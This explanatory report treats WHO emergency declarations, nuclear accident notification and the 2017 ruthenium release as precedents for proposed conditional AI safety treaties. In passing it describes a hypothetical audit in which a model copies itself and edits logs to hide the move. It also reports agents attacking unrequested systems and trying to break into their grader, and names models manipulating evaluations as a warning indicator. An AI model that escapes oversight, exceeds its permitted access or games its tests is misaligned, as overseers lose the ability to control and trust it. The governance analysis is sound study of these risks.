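# Trigger-activated international regimes as precedents for conditional AI treaties

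## How trigger-activated agreements work and which AI treaties would use them

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is a proposed international agreement that would let states keep developing advanced artificial intelligence until public testing institutes found that a particular model posed an unacceptable risk. States would then have to pause that model's development. The proposal is an example of a trigger-activated regime, a standing international arrangement whose main powers or duties begin only when a specified condition exists. The trigger is the formal finding or event that activates those powers or duties. If the trigger is a finding, the declaring authority is the person or body legally entitled to make it.

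No AI treaty of this kind is in force, but governments have run comparable arrangements in other fields for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO), a United Nations (UN) agency, can declare an international health emergency under rules that bind 196 states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous organisation within the UN system, receives governments' notices of nuclear accidents and passes them to other states. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), a body of member governments, sets catch limits after scientists have assessed the fish stocks. The UN Security Council, which has fifteen member states, five of them with a veto, can impose binding sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace. The records of these four bodies are the closest thing to evidence of how a conditional AI treaty would work.

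### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs public debate about threats to human survival, proposed a conditional AI treaty in November 2024. Its director, Otto Barten, wrote in TIME that a group of states including at least the United States and China should agree to stop potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI came too close to loss of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Barten built on a paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that recommended "if-then commitments", which take effect if a leading model turns out to have a capability on an agreed list of dangerous ones.

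*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals of the previous two years and recommends provisions, beginning with a threshold of training compute. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to set a model's internal numbers, its weights, by running very large amounts of data through it. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the chips that supply it come from a concentrated industry, so governments can detect and count them. Earlier proposals put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10²⁴, a million billion billion operations, recurs in the drafts. The paper gives no number and leaves the testing institutes to set one, revise it and add other measures if compute proves too crude.

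Crossing the threshold would select a model for audit but would not by itself stop anything. AI safety institutes (AISIs), public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, would carry out the audit. By early 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes or something similar. China had no official one, but researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that between them did comparable work. Under the treaty, public auditors would test a model at intervals during its development, with at least partial access to its inner workings, while accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management. Scholefield and colleagues take it as a sign that public audits are workable that the British and American institutes had already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.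 The companies cooperated with those tests, so they are weaker evidence that an audit would work if a company wanted to avoid it.

If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use, states must ensure that its development pauses. The provisions also call for the institutes to "be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. When auditors can neither establish the danger nor rule it out, which may be the most common case, the first standard would let training continue and the second would not. In TIME, Barten had leaned towards putting the burden of proof on developers. A laboratory could go on building more general AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, which he gave as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. It is hard to see how any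 evaluation could support such a figure. The British institute stated in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

### The six working parts

Every trigger-activated regime needs a report that something may be wrong, an assessment of that report, a decision by the declaring authority, a grade of severity, consequences, and an end to the activation. To see how these connect, suppose a company is training a model on rented chips in a country that has joined a conditional AI treaty.

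Scholefield and colleagues would require cloud providers to report compute use and companies to report harmful incidents. For example, the provider that owns the chips might report to a national authority that a customer has passed the compute threshold, and an employee might report that the model behaved oddly in an internal test. Either report may come from someone with a commercial reason to keep quiet.

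The country's AISI then assesses the half-trained model. In a simulated computer network, the model copies itself to a second machine and edits the log that would have recorded the move. The testers record what happened, how often, and what it might mean outside the simulation, which is the difficult part to judge. Luca Righetti, whose work the 2025 paper discusses, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon.

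An assessment has no legal force until a declaring authority acts on it. In the imaginary case, the heads of the national institutes meet and find, by majority, that the risk is unacceptable. The majority rule is invented for this example because Scholefield and colleagues do not specify how several institutes would reach a joint finding. They expect that institutes would have to recognise each other's results, since security clearances may restrict the most in-depth tests to the developer's home country. The decision could then rest on evidence from testers employed by the government with the most to lose from a halt.

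Grading the severity of a risk allows the response to match the size of the danger. Here the institutes choose the middle of three levels, which requires training to stop but lets people keep using earlier versions of the model. The 2025 treaty has no such scale and classes a risk only as unacceptable or not. Another proposal under review, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, sets two thresholds. Above "tolerable" risk, only a joint international laboratory could develop a model, and above "unacceptable" risk, nobody could until adequate controls existed.

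Once a pause is triggered, the government orders the company to stop, the provider cuts off the chips, and inspectors check that the same job is not running elsewhere. States are ultimately responsible for enforcing the pause. Its scope is less clear. The provisions apply it to the model that the institutes examined, so a competitor with a similar model could continue until its own audit. The article in TIME described a wider halt to all potentially unsafe training.

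The company changes its training method, and the institutes test the model again and lift the pause. Another treaty might let the pause lapse after six months unless the institutes renewed it, which would shift the burden from the developer to the testers. The 2025 provisions contain no rule on resumption. For an agreement that caps training compute, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap and opens the next phase, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. A conditional treaty needs the same distinction, because the treaty has to stay in force for the next model after one pause is lifted.

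### Three kinds of trigger

Regimes differ most in what triggers them. One kind of trigger is an expert finding, as when the WHO's Director-General declares a health emergency after hearing from a committee of specialists. Another is a political vote, as when the Security Council finds a threat to the peace, which requires nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The third is a numerical threshold that applies automatically. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, though it may contest the presumption.

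Numerical triggers are quick to apply and leave little to dispute, but they measure only a proxy for the danger. Experts can assess the danger directly if their tests are sound and their employers don't interfere. A vote has the authority of the states that will have to comply, but it also reflects their interests. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses a compute threshold to select which models the institutes examine, and the institutes then judge which of those models must stop.

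A more recent proposal, Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), mixes the kinds differently. Wagman suggests that the two countries agree in advance on early-warning indicators, and that specified steps in development slow or pause when the indicators show a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, wants the slowdown or pause to take effect before anyone has built the dangerous capability. Some of the suggested indicators are countable, such as unusual growth in the use of chips. Others, such as increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own evaluations, need someone to interpret them, so the pact would still need some declaring authority.

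### Treaties that restrict AI from the start

Other proposals would take effect without a trigger. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require regulation of those above 10²¹ from the day it enters into force. A conference would review the limits at least once a year.

The most detailed draft of this type comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that considers building superhuman AI under present conditions a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that some existing models had already passed when it was written. Developers would have to report runs between 10²²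 and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand and get written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms make a fixed compute limit less effective. It cites a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²³ two years later.

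This permanent regime includes a trigger. Article IV allows the agreement's technical body to pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until that body considers it safe to proceed. The clause works like a small-scale version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, except that it applies to runs already under supervision and requires no finding of unacceptable risk. A weakness is that the United States and China, the founding members of the agreement's Executive Council, can each veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pause orders. Either government could therefore block a pause on a run by one of its own companies.

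Under the conditional treaty, if the institutes cannot agree that a risk is unacceptable, the treaty does not require a pause. Under the MIRI draft, a run cannot begin if the American and Chinese inspectors disagree about it. The burden moves to whoever wants the run stopped only after both have approved it.

### The argument over waiting

Supporters of conditional treaties start from uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. The article *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* notes that forecasts range from two or three years to a decade, and argues that a conditional treaty handles this by limiting development only when serious threats are close. States would keep the benefits of AI in the meantime and would not have to accept an immediate global pause, which Barten thought many would find politically unpalatable. The US and China could also each sign without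 giving the other an advantage. Wagman similarly argues for negotiating when to brake, because neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a catastrophe.

Critics fear that the trigger will come too late or never. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, and that a halt must come before such a system exists. Once one exists, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments must also control everyone who runs it. During a delay, more chips also spread around the world, and states have time to build secret facilities. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for a prohibition now, without waiting for another warning shot. A reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of Barten's article, objected that the proposal promised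 a solution but left the crucial details to the institutes.

The critics' point about delay is stronger now than in 2024, when Barten wrote in TIME that all existing AI was far below the level of loss of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their work. He proposes slowing progress rather than halting it, with outside evaluators working inside the companies and international coordination as a later step. But he worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. On that timetable, governments relying on a treaty triggered by evidence would have months at most to get from the first report to an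 enforced pause.

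## The duty to report an outbreak or a nuclear accident

The first report of a danger usually has to come from the government of the country where it arose, which often has reasons to keep quiet. The rules on disease outbreaks counter this with deadlines, a fixed questionnaire and a right for the WHO to follow up rumours. The rules on nuclear accidents are looser and leave the main judgement to the state that had the accident.

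### From a hospital ward to Geneva

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the WHO's rules on health risks that cross borders. The 1969 version covered six diseases, and by 1981 only cholera, yellow fever and plague remained, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. A government that found a new disease had no duty to report it. Under the 2005 revision, states must report any event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a PHEIC.

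The current text, sent to governments with the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. Local health workers must be able to spot illness or deaths above the level expected for the place and season, and must report them upwards immediately. Regional officials confirm the reports and pass urgent ones to the national authorities, who must be able to assess them all within 48 hours. If an event is notifiable, the national authorities have 24 hours from the assessment to notify the WHO through a national focal point, an office the WHO can reach at any time.

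An outbreak report should reach the World Health Organization in Geneva within three days of reaching the national government. The count starts only when the national government receives the report, so a provincial official who withholds it can delay everything that follows without the government missing a deadline.

The national assessment follows a flowchart in Annex 2 of the regulations. A government must notify even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several other diseases, officials must answer four questions, and two "yes" answers make notification compulsory. The same questions apply to any other event of possible international concern, including one with an unknown cause. The 2024 amendments added an explicit reference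 to clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause.

Suppose a hospital in a port city admits eleven people with severe pneumonia in nine days. Tests for influenza and the known coronaviruses are negative, and two of the patients are nurses from the ward. The report reaches the health ministry at nine on Monday morning.

| Question in Annex 2 | What the ministry knows | Answer |
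|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Eleven severe cases is a lot for one hospital, and the guidance treats infected health staff as a sign of high impact. | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Nobody has identified the cause. | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | One patient attended an international trade fair two weeks before falling ill. | Yes |
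| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Foreign journalists have started to call, which the guidance counts as a sign of this risk. | Yes |

The first two answers are enough to require notification. The ministry has until nine on Wednesday to finish its assessment and until nine on Thursday, at the latest, to notify the WHO. The duty applies even if the ministry doesn't know what the disease is or where it came from, and it covers laboratory leaks as well as natural outbreaks.

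An official who wanted to avoid notifying could read the same facts differently. Eleven cases might be a bad winter, the nurses might have caught an ordinary pneumonia that the tests missed, and the trade fair might be a coincidence. That leaves one "yes", for the journalists, and under the flowchart the ministry would then reassess when it learns more. The regulations do not require anyone outside the government to check the answers. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" in the provision on keeping the WHO advised of such borderline events, but this is still weaker than the duty to notify.

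### Rumours and verification

The WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as a newspaper, a doctor who posts a chest scan online, or another government. A state that finds an infected traveller, a contaminated shipment or disease-carrying insects from abroad must tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. If a visitor to the trade fair falls ill after returning home, the government there may therefore report the outbreak even if the first government did not.

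The WHO must ask the government concerned to verify an unofficial report before acting on it. The government then has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and to provide the public health information it has. A ministry that has avoided investigating can meet this deadline and still reveal very little.

The WHO must then offer to help with the assessment. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, the WHO "should" share what it knows with other states, taking the government's views into account. Before the amendments the word was "may", and that weaker wording was in force when China reported the first cases of what became COVID-19. WHO experts can go to the site only if the government requests or accepts their help. A state that fails to notify faces no fine or other penalty. Another state can open a dispute, but arbitration is compulsory only between states that have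 agreed to it.

### How Sweden detected Chernobyl

No worldwide treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers who had picked up contamination outdoors set off radiation alarms at the gates of Forsmark, a nuclear power plant on Sweden's Baltic coast. They were leaving the plant according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), but arriving according to *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986), a paper from the same institute. The managers could find nothing wrong with their reactors but evacuated everyone they could spare, about 800 people according to the Kyiv Post.

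The institute heard of the alarm at about ten and convened its emergency group half an hour later. The Studsvik research centre, 200 kilometres down the coast, soon reported abnormal readings too, as did colleagues in Finland and Denmark. At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of sensitive air filters for detecting nuclear weapons tests. Its scientists analysed the latest filter from Stockholm, and the proportions of different radioactive substances on it showed that there had been a reactor accident. Meteorologists used wind data to trace Stockholm's air back over the Baltic republics, Belarus and Ukraine. By about one o'clock the defence scientists had ruled out every Swedish reactor and drawn up a list of five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

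TIME reported that Soviet officials insisted for six hours that nothing had happened. At nine that evening, nearly three days after the explosion at Chernobyl, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement admitting that an accident had damaged a reactor.

An earlier warning would have helped Sweden. Some of the country's permanent radiation monitors registered the first contaminated air when it arrived on 27 April, but the institute began collecting their data systematically only on the 28th. Radioactive iodine passes quickly from grass to cows to milk, so the institute had farmers keep dairy cows indoors wherever the fallout exceeded a limit. A government that learns of a release at once can prepare such measures before the cloud arrives.

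### The two conventions of 1986

The IAEA's member states adopted two conventions at a special session on 24–26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One of them, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, needed the consent of only three states to take effect and was in force by 27 October. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties to it.

The duty to notify depends on three conditions. An accident must involve a listed type of facility or activity, it must release radioactive material or be likely to, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The list includes reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, transport, and radioactive materials in medicine, industry and spacecraft.

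Once the conditions hold, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then "promptly" provide details, including the assumed cause, the quantity of radioactive material released, the weather and the protective measures taken. Unlike the health regulations, the convention sets no deadline in hours.

The convention also does not define "significance", so the state that had the accident decides whether the release was significant enough to report. Leaving out a number has some merit, because the harm from a given release depends on wind and rain. In 1986, some of the heaviest fallout in Sweden landed around Gävle, while the far north received very little. But nobody outside the country is responsible for reviewing the state's judgement, and the convention gives the IAEA no counterpart to the WHO's right to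 demand verification. An affected neighbour may ask for more information, but only a state that has already supplied some has a duty to answer. A state that believes another has broken the rules must spend up to a year in consultations before it can force the dispute into arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and governments may opt out of both procedures when they join.

Nuclear weapons are not on the list. States "may" notify others of unlisted accidents, so reporting an accident with a warhead is voluntary. The duty does cover a leak from a submarine's reactor. In a note to the IAEA, China (1986) promised to report unlisted accidents that might have effects across borders.

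The companion convention, on assistance after a nuclear accident or radiological emergency, took effect on 26 February 1987 and has 128 parties by the OECD NEA's count. It sets up a framework for states and the IAEA to send prompt help. The prospect of assistance gives a government an incentive to report an accident, although a country with a large nuclear industry may not need the help.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

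In the autumn of 2017 a radioactive cloud crossed most of Europe, and no government reported an accident. On 2 October a laboratory in Milan alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network of radiation laboratories in 22 countries, that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. Ruthenium-106 is a product of nuclear fission with a half-life of about a year, and monitors had not detected it in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl. Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories reported it too later that day.

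Two years later Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues compiled more than 1,100 air measurements and about 200 fallout measurements in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. The highest European reading, from Romania, was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or about one radioactive decay every six seconds in each cubic metre of air, which is far too little to harm anyone. But the amount released at the source was large. Masson and colleagues give an estimate of 250 terabecquerels, or 250 trillion decays per second, compared with about half a terabecquerel of the same substance from a 1993 explosion at the Tomsk-7 plant in Siberia.

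They identified the origin largely by elimination. A damaged reactor would have released many other radioactive substances, but the filters held almost nothing but ruthenium. Medical sources contain far too little of it. Russian officials had suggested a satellite whose radioactive battery burned up on re-entry, but contamination should then have increased with altitude. At Sonnblick, an Austrian mountain station above 3,000 metres, the reading was 0.17 millibecquerels, compared with 4.9 in the nearby town of Klagenfurt. The filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of only 39 days and would have decayed during a long period in orbit. A source in Romania was unlikely because the cloud was already wide enough to reach many of the country's stations at once.

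The remaining possible source was a plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. Wind calculations indicated that the contaminated air over Romania had passed Mayak, a large Russian reprocessing complex in the southern Urals, on 25 or 26 September. The ratio of the two kinds of ruthenium indicated that the fuel had left its reactor no more than about two years earlier, which is unusually recent for reprocessing. Mayak had an order for an intensely radioactive cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy, which would have been easier to make from fresh fuel. It cancelled the order soon after the release. Masson and colleagues suggest that work on the cerium source may have caused the release, but they have no direct evidence for this.

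The evidence that Mayak was the source has weak points. Only two of the wind paths the researchers calculated, at three-hour intervals, passed very close to the site. A French campaign group took eight soil samples around it, all from at least about 16 kilometres away. Only one contained abnormal amounts of ruthenium, and less than might be expected from a major release. Masson and colleagues therefore call Mayak a "likely candidate". Hopp, Zok and colleagues later strengthened the case in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020) by measuring the stable ruthenium isotopes on an air filter from Vienna. The mixture matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, which Mayak routinely reprocesses, but not the production of plutonium for weapons.

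On 7 October 2017 the IAEA asked 43 countries for data on ruthenium and its possible sources. All of them sent data, but none declared an accident. In November the Russian weather service disclosed that ruthenium at Argayash, near the Mayak nuclear plant, had reached 986 times the previous month's level, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that Russia's environment ministry attacked the service for an "incompetent evaluation". Mayak and its owner, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, denied any involvement. Bellona (2017) noted, however, that in December a senior official at the plant came close to conceding that the ruthenium could have come from there.

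A Russian institute then set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018. It heard from a Russian inspector who had visited Mayak in November and seen no anomalies. European regulators asked for on-site measurements but got no positive answer, according to *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by ENSREG, the regulators' joint group. The commission did not agree on a source. No country had accepted responsibility by the time Hopp and colleagues published their results.

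Even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, Russia may not have broken the convention. The cloud was harmless by the time it reached other countries, so a government could argue that it had no safety significance there. But the convention covers releases that "could be" significant, so the better reading is that the duty depends on what might happen, judged when the material escapes. Whoever released 250 terabecquerels in the Urals could hardly have known then where the wind would carry it or where rain would bring it down.

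### Why governments stay silent

Governments that hide an accident or an outbreak seldom explain why, so others have to infer their motives from what they stood to lose. The most obvious losses are in trade and travel. After India reported plague in the city of Surat in 1994, several countries suspended flights or stopped importing Indian goods. Even though the French radiation institute saw no health risk in Europe from the ruthenium cloud, it suggested random checks on food from the region where the release probably began, according to *Russia named as likely source of Europe radioactivity spike* (Charlton, 2017).

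Under the fourth question in Annex 2, governments must report a serious outbreak that is likely to provoke trade restrictions, even if it is neither unusual nor likely to spread abroad. The rule is sensible in principle, but it places the strictest duty on the governments with the most to lose by obeying it.

Reputation also matters, because Rosatom sells reactors abroad and could lose customers after an accident at one of its plants. Mayak also has a history of secrecy. The Soviet Union hid a 1957 waste tank explosion there for decades, although it forced the evacuation of more than 10,000 people. The environment ministry's attack on the weather service shows that officials who publish awkward measurements may also face consequences at home.

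Some provisions reduce the harm a state risks by reporting. Unless the state agrees, the WHO may not make its notification generally available to other states until certain conditions are met, such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread. This gives the government time to investigate before its neighbours start closing borders, but it also leaves those neighbours uninformed. Offers of expert help also encourage reporting, particularly by poorer countries that cannot identify a new disease on their own.

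Independent detection does more, because it reduces what a government can gain by silence. Once Sweden had its radiation readings, the Soviet denial lasted only hours. When the whole world can see an accident, as at Fukushima in 2011, the government can mainly decide only how serious to call it. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect incidents on an AI company's servers.

However, detection from abroad is a poor substitute for prompt notice. Most European laboratories change their air filters once a week, and the Milan alert came about a week after the ruthenium escaped. By then the cloud had passed its peak in Romania. If it had been dangerous, people there would have breathed it in before anyone could warn them.

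Foreign instruments are also better at showing that something happened than at proving who was responsible. The Chernobyl reactor was in ruins and had contaminated much of Europe, so the Soviet government could not deny the accident for long. The ruthenium release was over within about a day, hurt nobody abroad and came from a region that foreign inspectors could not freely enter. Masson and colleagues had far more data than the Swedes had in 1986, but they could not get access to the plant, which might have settled the question.

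## How the WHO decides whether to declare an emergency

The WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. The Director-General must consult the affected government and a committee of outside experts, but neither can overrule the decision. Directors-General have declared nine emergencies since 2009. Critics have called some of these declarations premature and others months late, and researchers who compared the published reasons found that similar outbreaks had led to different decisions.

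### The legal test

Article 1 of the regulations, in the version that the WHO sent to governments in 2024, defines a PHEIC as an "extraordinary event" that poses "a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease" and may "require a coordinated international response".

Parts of this definition are easy to meet. A public health risk is a likelihood of harm, so the disease need not have crossed a border yet, and it is enough that the event might require a coordinated response. "Disease" covers any illness that could do significant harm, whatever its origin, including illness caused by chemical or radioactive releases. But Article 1 does not define "extraordinary", and committees have disagreed about that term more than any other part of the definition.

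An event becomes a PHEIC only when the Director-General determines that it is one. This applies even to smallpox, although governments must report every case.

### The committee and the final word

If the Director-General thinks an emergency is under way, he or she must first consult the government of the affected country. If they agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a panel of experts formed for that event, which temporary recommendations to issue to states. These are non-binding and cover measures such as screening travellers. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General also asks the committee whether there is an emergency. In practice, committees routinely advise on both questions.

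The Director-General convenes the committee and chooses its members, mostly from a standing roster of experts to which each state may name one person. The Director-General must choose members with the expertise the event calls for and take account of fair regional representation. At least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state, but this is not required. The committee elects its own chair. The Director-General sets the agenda, supplies the information and drafts any recommendations for the members to consider. These powers give the Director-General considerable influence over a body that is supposed to give independent advice.

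The affected government has a right to present its case to the committee, but it may not ask to postpone the meeting. It can later propose ending the emergency.

Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider:

- information from the affected state
- the Annex 2 flowchart that governments use when deciding whether to notify
- the committee's advice
- scientific principles and the available evidence
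- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic

Under Article 49, the Director-General then makes the final decision and must send it to all states, along with the Emergency Committee's membership and views. The regulations have no rule on whether the committee should vote or seek consensus. They do provide for majority votes and signed dissents in the Review Committee, a separate panel that advises on changes to the regulations.

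Giving one person the last word prevents the kind of deadlock that could arise between the testing institutes under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

The procedure can also be quick. According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, the first committee met by teleconference in April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. Slides from the WHO (2023) show that members have met only by video call since COVID-19 and receive their papers through a shared online folder.

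### The nine emergencies

| Emergency | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika and linked neurological disorders | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola, Kivu region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
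| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox, first declaration | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, second declaration | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In force in August 2026 |

The table omits outbreaks for which a committee met but the WHO did not declare an emergency. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) lists three: Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), yellow fever in 2016, and an Ebola outbreak in the DRC shortly before the one in Kivu.

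### Swine flu and MERS

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the H1N1 emergency on the day the committee first met, about a month after doctors detected the first cases. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* records that the committee first proposed that countries look harder for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness. The committee said it needed more information. The virus had appeared in only three countries, and the WHO's separate pandemic scale, since abandoned, was still one phase below the phase for sustained spread between people.

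The pandemic was mild for most people who caught it, and critics accused the WHO of feeding public fear. The WHO also kept the committee members' names secret at first, which made it harder to answer suspicions about their motives. WHO-sponsored researchers later estimated that the pandemic killed about as many people as seasonal flu does, but took more years of life because more of the dead were under 65.

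The criticism that the WHO overreacted relies heavily on hindsight. In April 2009 nobody knew how deadly the virus was, and a new influenza strain spreading between countries is close to a textbook case for declaring an emergency.

With MERS, a new coronavirus, the WHO was much slower. It received the first notification in September 2012, and Chan convened a committee about ten months later. The members first asked for eight more days to consider. They met ten times in all, the last in September 2015, and never advised a declaration, mainly because the virus did not spread steadily from person to person and outbreaks stayed largely inside hospitals. In 2015, MERS caused 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths in South Korea. At the last meeting the committee warned that the world would remain at "significant risk for further outbreaks" until control improved, which sounds very much like a public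 health risk to other states. No pandemic followed, so the refusals did little visible harm.

### Ebola in 2014 and 2019

The WHO published its official notice of the West African Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014. The committee first met on 6 August, when Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria had all reported cases, and it agreed at that meeting that the outbreak satisfied every condition for an emergency. The delay came before that meeting. The Director-General decides when the committee meets, and the regulations set no deadline.

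After the 2014 Ebola outbreak quickly overwhelmed West Africa's health services, *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* proposed making a country's need for outside help a primary condition for declaring an emergency. The regulations treated that need as secondary to considerations such as the current number of cases. Under the proposal, a country with few laboratories and doctors would qualify early, before the case count became alarming.

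The epidemic infected about 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000. Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) argue in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* that the experience gave international institutions strong incentives to act early whenever Ebola reappears. The next big outbreak, in the Kivu region in 2018, fits that view poorly. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, convened the committee within a few months, but it advised against a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019.

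In April 2019 the WHO's emergency committee said that declaring an emergency over the Ebola outbreak in Congo would bring "no added benefit". By mid-June the disease had killed more than 1,400 people and had crossed into Uganda. The committee then called the outbreak extraordinary, accepted that the Ugandan cases were international spread, and asked other countries for more money. It still concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria for an emergency. Its members had discussed at length the unintended consequences of a declaration, including damage to the Congolese economy.

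On 14 July the authorities confirmed a case in Goma, a city with an international airport on the Rwandan border. Three days later the committee changed its advice and Tedros declared an emergency, more than 11 months after the outbreak began. The committee described Goma as a gateway to the rest of the country and the world. It also hoped that a declaration would make the world "take notice", although the definition of an emergency doesn't mention attention. The outbreak had already met the legal condition on international spread in June, though the Goma case raised the risk of wider spread.

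### Two decisions on mpox

Mpox, formerly monkeypox, is a viral disease that had mostly affected remote parts of West and Central Africa. When it began spreading in countries that had never had an outbreak, the committee met in June 2022 and advised against declaring an emergency, partly because few patients were severely ill. Most members still opposed a declaration when the committee met again in July, but Tedros declared an emergency anyway. It was the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee's advice on whether to declare one.

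Two international lawyers criticized the yes-or-no choice in comments to Devex on the monkeypox debate. Gian Luca Burci said it hindered clear assessment of events that "don't necessarily check all the boxes", and Lawrence Gostin thought an intermediate level of alert would have helped.

Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023 after cases fell. But cases in the DRC were rising that year, and a new variant that could spread through sexual contact was emerging there. Rich countries had vaccinated people at risk, while the DRC, at the centre of the epidemic, had no vaccine. Tedros declared a second emergency on 14 August 2024, a day after the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a continental emergency under its own procedure. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, an article on that procedure, welcomes it as a pivotal development for Africa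 and notes repeated criticism of the WHO committees' membership, deliberations and use of the criteria.

WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) reports that members were unanimous this time, agreeing in June 2025 that mpox still met the criteria. The argument over the 2024 decision is mainly about why it took so long.

### Do committees apply the criteria consistently?

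Mullen and colleagues collected all 66 statements the committees issued by early 2020, covering nine outbreaks. They checked which of the three parts of the definition each statement relied on and how the committee explained its view. They left out the press conferences, where what the public learned depended on what journalists asked.

They found large inconsistencies in the committees' reasoning. When the Zika committee first recommended declaring an emergency, its statement did not mention the risk of international spread or the need for a coordinated response. The yellow fever committee mentioned a risk to other states and a need for more international support, but did not recommend declaring an emergency. H1N1 and Zika were judged "extraordinary" partly because little was known about the viruses, yet the committee for MERS never applied that word to it, although it was also new and poorly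 understood. The polio committee cited the approaching Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason to fear international spread. The MERS committee did not, although MERS was circulating in Saudi Arabia, which hosts the pilgrimage.

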